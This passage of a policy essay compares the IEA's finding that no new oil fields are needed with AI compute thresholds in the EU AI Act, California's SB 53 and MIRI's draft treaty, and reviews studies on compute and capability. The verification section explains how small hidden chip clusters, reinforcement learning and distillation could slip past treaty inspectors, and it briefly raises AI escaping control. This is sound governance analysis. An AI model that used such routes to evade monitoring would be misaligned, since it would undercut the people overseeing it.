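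Jackdaw and Rosebank were both new fields under the 2021 roadmap, since neither had approval when it was published. The IEA's 2023 update adopted a later cut-off, and Jackdaw had been approved early enough to count as existing. Rosebank was approved the day after the update appeared, so whether it met the cut-off depends on how strictly one reads "2023". The court then cancelled both approvals, and an approval date gives no clear answer for a nearly finished field that has lost its approval. The British government counted both fields as existing throughout because they already had licences. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics, who opposes both projects, recalls that experts had warned Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister until July 2024, against "any new development of oil and gas fields", which covers both fields regardless of when they were licensed.

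The case supports the argument about sunk capital, though not in a way that helps campaigners. The government was legally free to refuse the Jackdaw application, but in economic terms the project was almost a working gas field, so refusing it would have had nearly all the costs of closing one. By the time the court ruled, it was too late for the easier fight that Green and colleagues describe. A ban on new approvals works best if legal challenges are settled before construction starts. A ban on new licences avoids this problem but allows every project that already has a licence.

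### Shell and the Hague appeal court

On 26 May 2021, eight days after the roadmap appeared, a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered the emissions of Shell's suppliers and customers as well as its own. The case, brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie and several others, concerned what a company owes the public rather than what a government may permit.

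Shell appealed, and on 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order. The judges agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which an individual company must cut them. They also doubted that a limit on customers' emissions would achieve anything, because Shell could meet it by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and another trader would sell it instead.

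The court discussed new fields in its judgment, although nobody had asked it to ban them. The judges wrote that it is reasonable to expect oil and gas companies investing in production to consider how a further expansion of supply would affect the energy transition. They added that Shell's planned investments in new fields might be at odds with this, but they did not decide the question because the claim before them was for a cut in emissions. The passage therefore places no obligation on Shell, but it gave Milieudefensie a reason to try again. In May 2025 the group announced a second case, against Shell's development of new fields.

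In such a case, whether a field counts as "new" would depend on the company's own decision to invest, wherever the field is. A Dutch judgment could cover Shell's projects in Brazil or Nigeria, whereas a British licensing ban applies only in British waters. The narrower demand also avoids one of the difficulties that defeated the first case, because nobody has agreed how to divide a global cut of 45% among companies. If the world needs no new fields at all, no such division is necessary. The objection about other traders remains, however, because a rival might develop a field that Shell gave up.

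### The pushback

Producers objected at once. In June 2021, Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, called the roadmap a sequel to the film *La La Land*. A more careful objection is that the scenario shows what would follow if demand fell by three quarters, and does not tell companies what to do. On this view, a company that stops investing before demand falls will only lose its customers to other producers or push up the price.

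This reading of the roadmap is correct, but governments often want to use it while also claiming to be on course for 1.5°C. Green and colleagues point out that arguments for new projects assume that governments will miss the climate goals they share. A government cannot easily justify the same field by saying both that it expects the world to miss the goal and wants oil in reserve, and that it is pursuing the goal.

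In the United States, critics attacked the IEA itself. In March 2024, two senior Republicans in Congress, John Barrasso and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, accused the agency of abandoning its duty to protect energy security and becoming a cheerleader for the energy transition. In July 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Bloomberg that the United States would either reform the way the IEA works or leave it. Wright objected mainly to the agency's forecast that world oil demand would soon peak, which is separate from the NZE because the NZE is not a forecast.

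In November 2025 the IEA brought back a scenario it had dropped several years earlier, in which governments adopt no new policies and oil demand keeps growing until 2050. It is hard to say how much the American pressure influenced this decision. Forecasters can reasonably publish a scenario without new policies, and the IEA kept the NZE in the same report. But the finding owed much of its influence to the agency's standing, which a threat from its most powerful member could weaken even if the agency's numbers stayed the same.

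The dispute over a supposed reversal came between these two events, in September 2025. Newspapers and industry supporters took the IEA's study of decline rates as a sign that the agency had changed its position on new fields, but the study repeats the 2021 conclusion.

Many of the 2025 headlines said that the world needs new fields, without adding that this holds only if demand stays high. Many campaigners had made a similar mistake in 2021, when they said that the world needs no new fields but left out the condition that demand has to fall first. The agency is partly to blame, because its press release and its director both omitted that condition in 2021. The unconditional rule spread much more widely than a conditional one would have, but it also let critics present a reminder of the condition as a retreat.

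### Whether approvals have slowed

Companies have kept approving new fields. Global Energy Monitor counted at least 20 that received final approval in 2023, two years after the roadmap. Together they hold about 8 billion barrels of oil equivalent, as much energy as the world's oil supply provides in about 80 days. These companies planned to approve another 64 fields by the end of the decade. The IEA's estimate of output from projects approved after its first cut-off also points to a steady flow of new supply.

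These counts cannot show what would have happened without the finding. Companies approve fewer fields when prices are low or borrowing is expensive, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused a price shock in the years after 2021. A fall in approvals would therefore have been weak evidence that the norm was working, and the fact that approvals continued does not prove that it had no effect on individual projects.

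Its effect is easier to see in Britain, where the government has promised to stop licensing exploration and the courts held up two large fields for well over a year. Even there, the NSTA expects companies to spend more than £58 billion on exploration and production between 2026 and 2030. The licensing ban does not stop any of the 14 projects approaching a consent decision, which account for £10 billion of investment.

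## Laws and treaty drafts: where the line for AI has been written down

Unlike Britain's ban on new oil and gas licences, the laws that set a numerical threshold for AI allow developers to train models above it, but impose extra duties on those who do. The texts that would forbid large training runs are still drafts, written by researchers. Both the laws and the drafts use FLOP as their unit, which makes their numbers look more comparable than they are.

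### Thresholds that trigger duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with a total of more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause, for example to public health or security. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

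The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model that falls below the threshold but is as capable as the leading ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends this use of compute as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

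The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply. They also consider whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

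Developers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to give companies more time to meet its rules on high-risk AI systems. The amendments left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

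The 10²⁵ threshold may change. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can raise it without a new law. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

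As companies train larger models, more models cross a numerical threshold, so governments that want to regulate only the leaders have a reason to raise it. But algorithmic progress also makes models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, until President Trump revoked it on returning to office.

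A three-month training run on 100,000 chips would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds all of these thresholds, but none of the three measures would have stopped it.

### When an old model counts as new

*Article 111* of the EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls this grandfathering, but it is a two-year postponement, because the same duties then apply to old and new models.

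The same article contains a more lasting exemption for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. If a system was on the market before the rules for its category begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, which is closer to how existing oil fields are treated. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

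An exemption of this kind needs a test for how much change is too much. For general-purpose models, lawmakers and researchers have proposed very different ones:

| Rule | Training added to an existing model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original developer | Any amount | Still the same model |
| EU, another company | More than a third of the original training compute | A new model, with duties limited to the change |
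| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning | A separate regulated model |
| Example treaty (2025) | More than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The one-third rule binds only companies other than the model's original developer, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that if such a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, it should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

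The EU's leniency towards original developers does little harm because the law only imposes duties. It counts training cumulatively, so a company that keeps extending an old model will eventually pass 10²⁵ FLOP and take on the extra duties. The same definition would be a serious loophole in a ban, and the example treaty closes it with a low fixed limit.

### A draft that would forbid large training runs

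The treaty is the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. By superintelligence it means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced four limits:

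- Nobody may conduct a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it.
- A run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP in a post-training run, and any training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training.

The developer of a run in the monitored range would have to show the inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. A sister version of the text, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, is less strict, treating 30 days without a reply as approval unless the international agency asks for more time. Both versions allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

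The draft treaty's limit on post-training is strict. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the EU's rule, another company could add about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training before the result counted as a new model. The treaty would allow at most 10²³ FLOP in one run, or 2% of the original. But the limit applies to each run, and neither the draft's definitions nor its article on training specifies whether several runs on the same model count toward the limit together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series of runs, but only if each one exceeded 10²² FLOP.

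The treaty would also restrict research, because research would otherwise weaken the limit on compute every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵) would achieve what had required 10²⁴, and it would be too small to need approval. Some advances come faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of progress by itself.

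The treaty would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and methods of spreading a training run across many small sites. The commentary extends the restriction to better methods of running models, so it would also limit how much a company could improve an old model without retraining it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, could continue.

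A ban on new oil fields can work without restricting geological research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting AI research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no way around it. If they are right, a ban on new frontier AI training cannot rest on a compute threshold alone in the way that a ban on new oil fields can rest on an approval date.

### What happens to models that already exist

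The treaty would restrict training, but people could keep using every model made before it took effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that this includes models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 such models already existed.

Like the words "already committed" in the IEA's finding, this exemption uses a date to decide what may continue, so a large old project is allowed even where a smaller new one is not. The allowance for post-training is similar to the investment that the IEA permits in existing fields, because owners can maintain and adapt what they have, within limits.

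The treaty is stricter than the IEA about unfinished projects. The IEA exempted fields that companies had approved but not yet built, whereas a company halfway through a large training run when the treaty took effect would have to stop. Even if the half-trained model counted as an existing one, any further training would be post-training and could use at most 10²³ FLOP per run, which a cluster of 100,000 chips can perform in about 40 minutes.

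The reasons for the exemption also differ. The IEA exempted existing fields because its scenario still needed their oil. MIRI exempts existing models partly because it does not consider them a threat to humanity, and partly because no government can recall every copy of an open-weight model. Governments can still prevent large modifications, because these need many chips.

An exemption by date also gives companies a reason to hurry. Nobody could train a comparable model after the treaty took effect, so a model finished the week before might keep its lead for as long as the treaty lasted. An AI company could start and finish a frontier model while diplomats were still negotiating, which an oil company could not do with a new field.

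### Why the limit is so low

MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but by the time anyone can test a dangerous model, it may be too late to contain it. The case for a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold therefore depends partly on how closely compute tracks capability, which is an empirical question.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also expects methods to improve during the year or two before the treaty comes into force. If they improve threefold a year for two years, 10²⁴ FLOP will then achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ achieved at the start. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore permit fairly capable new models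 by the time it applies, even if it sounds drastic when proposed.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. A government that does not consider a model of that size risky enough for special duties is unlikely to agree to ban it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many organisations that are far from the frontier. MIRI concedes that too low a limit would "leave a huge amount of value on the table".

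Scher and colleagues argue that AI probably becomes unacceptably dangerous at some level above today's best models. Because nobody knows how far above, they say new models should stay below today's best. They present their numbers as a first guess for negotiators to revise. They add that arms treaties have often set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out thousands of nuclear warheads.

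Those treaties were harsher than MIRI's in one respect, because they took away weapons that countries already had, while MIRI's would leave every existing model in use. But the precedents show only that governments will accept low limits when they fear the alternative. The gap between the numbers mostly reflects what each is meant to prevent. Someone who believes that the next few generations of models could end human life has good reason to prefer 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, while someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals might think that the EU's approach of testing large models and reducing their risks is enough.

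### Telling training from use

The largest AI data centres are as hard to hide as oil platforms. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, so an inspector who finds and counts the chips still cannot tell whether their owner is breaking the rules.

The first step under the treaty would be to locate the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Smaller clusters could stay outside these facilities because they would take so long to reach the banned level.

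Scher and colleagues work this out for 16 chips. An H100 performs up to 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at the less exact 8-bit precision. If the chips work at 8-bit precision and reach half their top speed, the doubling and the halving cancel out:

16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 730 days

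A two-year training run would be unprecedented, and somebody might well notice it. The lower limits give much less protection. The same 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in just over a week. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size and a downloaded model could exceed the 10²³ FLOP limit on modifying an existing model (post-training) after 73 days.

Larger hidden clusters would be a greater threat. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. If 1,000 chips worked as efficiently as the 16 in the example, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The ban would therefore depend heavily on tracking chip sales, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

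In declared facilities, the inspectors would have to tell training from inference. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also exploit the fact that chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data in training but exchange much less in inference. An operator with only slow connections between its chips could still serve an old model but could not easily train a new one.

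Chips that could reliably report their own use remotely would make verification easier, but Scher and colleagues expect fully secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the facilities that house the chips. If inspectors could not determine what a facility's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off. The treaty would still allow people to use old models, but these shutdowns could reduce the computing power available to run them.

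The arrangement also assumes that existing models are safe to use. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. The same would apply to a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods and so undermine the compute limits. Controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training, because inspectors would need to know what people were using the models for. Forbidden research using an existing model is also much harder to detect than the training of a new one.

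When they wrote the draft in August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously have such abilities. Models have become much more capable since. The exemption for existing models is only as safe as the most capable model it covers, so each year of delay makes it riskier.

Scher and colleagues also considered a harsher plan, in which governments would destroy AI chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. But hardly anyone could go on using today's large models, which is largely why Scher and colleagues chose monitoring instead.

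### When the limits should end

A ban on new oil fields hardly needs an end date, because demand for oil falls every year in the IEA's scenario. Limits on AI training would withhold something many people want more of, so governments would probably ask how long the limits would last. MIRI says they could last decades. Its suggested conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

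Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly dealt with a country that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends a first term of five years, assuming a compute limit like MIRI's. During the term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This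 means a country outside the treaty could not build a rival facility much faster than members could respond.

This plan would be easier to sign than one that might last for decades, but extending it requires agreement, so a government that wanted the limits to lapse would only have to refuse. Finke also acknowledges that a fixed end date lets companies prepare for a burst of development. They could spend the last year gathering chips and data, in which case the treaty would have delayed some of the training rather than prevented it.

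Some people want a permanent ban. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who thinks people should never develop certain levels of AI capability. Such a ban would not by itself remove any existing model below the forbidden level, but it would require a way to define and test that level.

Like MIRI, Finke expects people to remain free to use AI at least as powerful as today's while the limits are in force. Experience with those systems could help governments decide whether to relax the limits. One database recorded 370 incidents involving AI in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A fall in such numbers would be mildly encouraging, but Finke regards this as weak evidence because a good record with old models does not show that more capable ones would be safe. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

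## Measurements: does training compute track what a model can do?

Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and the relation is strong among the leading models. The relation shifts from year to year as methods improve, so how long a fixed compute limit stays useful depends on how fast it shifts.

### Why compute became the marker

The case for using compute is mostly practical. Compute is a single number, and Heim (2024) pointed out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that companies already calculate it before training to plan their budgets. A developer could stay below a limit on test scores by making a model do badly on the test without making it much less capable in general, whereas cutting compute usually weakens the model. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or methods. Because cost rises in proportion to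 compute, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Heim also noted a drawback, which is that companies publish their training compute less often than they used to. Most figures for leading models are therefore estimates by outsiders, including many used in the studies below.

These advantages would not matter if training compute had little to do with what a model can do. Heim called this link the most controversial part of the case.

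### How well compute predicts capability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested the link between training compute and capability in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and used a regression to separate the effect of compute from the effects of field-wide progress, lasting advantages of particular companies, and factors specific to each model.

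Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Differences in compute explained only about a third of the differences in score across all the models, but far more at the frontier. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first year of the data and 88% in the last few months, when the best model used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as the earlier one.

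Below the frontier, compute was a much poorer guide to what a model could do. Over the same period, the least compute that any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, the more efficient models got about 40 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones. That spread is wider than the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds. A compute threshold can therefore pick out the likely leaders quite well, but it is little help in judging the ability of any one model below it.

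*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute, based mainly on open-weight models. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

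They then checked whether estimates from one period still held for models released in the next. The estimates held on four of six tests, but in mathematics the best scores at a given level of compute kept rising. The four stable results are only limited evidence that a fixed line could last, because most of the periods were three months long, and a drift too small to notice in three months can be large after three years.

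### How fast the line drifts

The usual figure for the drift, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and looked at how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as a model grows:

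error = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results. They then added time to the formula, so that a newer model could perform as if it had more parameters and more data than it did. The size of this apparent increase measured how much methods had improved.

The study found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 8.4), or about 2.7, per year, which people usually round to three. The study deliberately left out post-training, and its data stop before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

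Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a common scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that capability depends on compute in this way:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This factor is very sensitive to k. It is four using only the Llama 2 family and 20 using only Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

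MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured the trend more directly. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median line implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold each year, and a weighted average implied 60-fold. These figures cover 2023 to 2025 and include post-training. But each line rests on only a few models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that one line of this kind implied an implausible 30,000-fold yearly fall.

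After reviewing the literature, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. A range this wide is a poor basis for a treaty, but even twofold a year implies a substantial drift.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a training run at a fixed compute limit will match a run that used rᵗ times as much compute at the start. If r is 3, a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after two years, match one that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times MIRI's limit, so at the same rate an equally capable model would fit under the limit after log 4 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.26 years, or 15 months.

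| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | What 10²⁴ FLOP matches after two years | When a model as able as DeepSeek-R1 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 9 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 7 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, higher figure | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 4 months |

DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer using up-to-date methods could have matched it with 10²⁴ FLOP by about April 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, within two years the draft treaty's limit would allow models as capable as those that only just reach California's threshold today.

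The bottom row is MIRI's measurement of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly smaller models reach a level that larger ones have already reached. It should not be read as a forecast, because smaller models often get there partly by learning from the larger ones. If a ban stopped anyone from training larger models, models below the line could keep catching up with the best existing ones, but they might not overtake them at the same speed.

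### Whether a cap would slow the drift

A limit on compute might also slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. Some methods improve efficiency more in larger runs. In the study's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeded 20,000-fold.

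According to the study, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from just two such changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Because compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, developers gained more from these changes every year without inventing anything else. A cap on compute would end that source of progress.

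But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to large models means extrapolating across five powers of ten. The experiments also left out post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data has contributed a great deal as well. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now select, clean and often generate text for the skills they want. They spend billions of dollars on this work, which doesn't require larger training runs. A cap would therefore probably slow the drift, but there is little reason to expect the drift to stop.

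### Gains without a larger pre-training run

GPT-5 is the clearest case where training compute did not predict which model was better. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it was better than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it took less compute to train. OpenAI achieved this by applying reinforcement learning heavily to a smaller model.

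Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reinforcement learning methods then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

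Rules that count all training compute cover reinforcement learning, but at first it added so little to the total that it hardly affected whether a model crossed the threshold. This part of the gap may close by itself. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months, and further growth would then noticeably raise the total.

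Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer a question, and this extra inference does not count towards any training threshold. Its contribution is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because developers train the models to use the extra reasoning steps well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a figure for the two combined. The highest score on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

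*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate what this could mean for a threshold. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or picks the best of many answers. The cost of extra inference limits how widely it can be used, because a developer pays for training once but pays for the longer reasoning with every question. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could answer a few hard questions this way but not serve millions of users. This limit is loosening, though, because the price of a given test score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

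A third route is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took only 3% as much compute to train. More recent evidence is less direct. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its training compute as small developers did. Part of that advantage probably comes from training its Phi models largely on text generated by other models, but the figure also includes everything else Microsoft did well.

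Distillation is a particular problem for a rule that exempts existing models. A model trained before the cut-off with 10²⁶ FLOP could remain in use, and developers could train many new models on its outputs, each with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who counted only the compute used to train a new model would miss most of the compute that contributed to it. However, a model trained only to imitate another cannot be expected to surpass it, so distillation spreads frontier abilities more than it extends them.

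The software around a model can also add to its abilities without further training. Epoch AI cites a rough calculation from 2023 that individual techniques for improving a finished model usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. These techniques included prompting a model to reason step by step, which developers have since built into the models themselves, so the range is a poor guide to what surrounding software adds today.

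### Reinforcement learning as a form of use

Training and using a model are hardest to tell apart in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training cycle. The model attempts each problem in a batch several times, and a checker scores the attempts. The computer then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and the changed model starts on the next batch. Generating the attempts is inference, and it runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers.

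Generation also takes up most of the time. In earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collected, it took about 70% to more than 90% of each step. In their own tests, which used shorter answers, it took 49% and 58%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on a small model for Cantonese, gives 81% and 87% for two versions in the main stage of reinforcement learning. That stage used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all the developers' other training of the models. Neither figure includes pre-training, because the developers started from models that were already pre-trained.

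These are shares of time, and inference accounts for a smaller share of FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns once from every token it generates, inference accounts for a quarter of the FLOP (2 ÷ 8). If developers discard three out of four attempts because the model would learn little from them, inference accounts for more than half (8 ÷ 14). Discarding is common. For example, under one widely used method, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it gets the same score.

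A compute threshold can handle this if it counts the generated attempts as training. Enforcing it is harder, because inspectors have to recognise that the attempts are part of training. The draft treaty's inspectors would look for the heavy traffic between chips that is typical of training. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend most of their time generating answers, which looks like ordinary service to users, and the system regularly sends updated parameters to the machines doing this. Those updates could reveal a training run, but they are harder to spot than months of constant heavy traffic.

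### When existing models do the research

Existing models can also help build their successors. AI companies already report that their models speed up their research, and MIRI feared that such use could undermine a limit on training.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether this process could keep accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. In its model, AI must take over a growing share of research tasks fast enough, because otherwise the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. The compute needed to run AI must also fall fast enough, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

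Each condition holds only if a ratio exceeds one. For efficiency, the ratio is the growth rate of AI's output per unit of compute divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07 in recent data. At that ratio, each doubling of all the research done so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and efficiency must more than double for progress to speed up. The ratio for taking over tasks is 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of them.

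Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of runaway progress. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and for training new systems, which a halt would restrict. Under a strict cap, AI researchers might discover a much better training method that nobody could legally use in a large run. They could still use it in a small run, which a fixed compute limit would not catch.

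In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a MIRI researcher, considers models that can automate AI research a turning point because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. If such a model could do the research by itself, governments could no longer protect a compute limit by tracking human researchers.

### The dispute between Hooker and Heim

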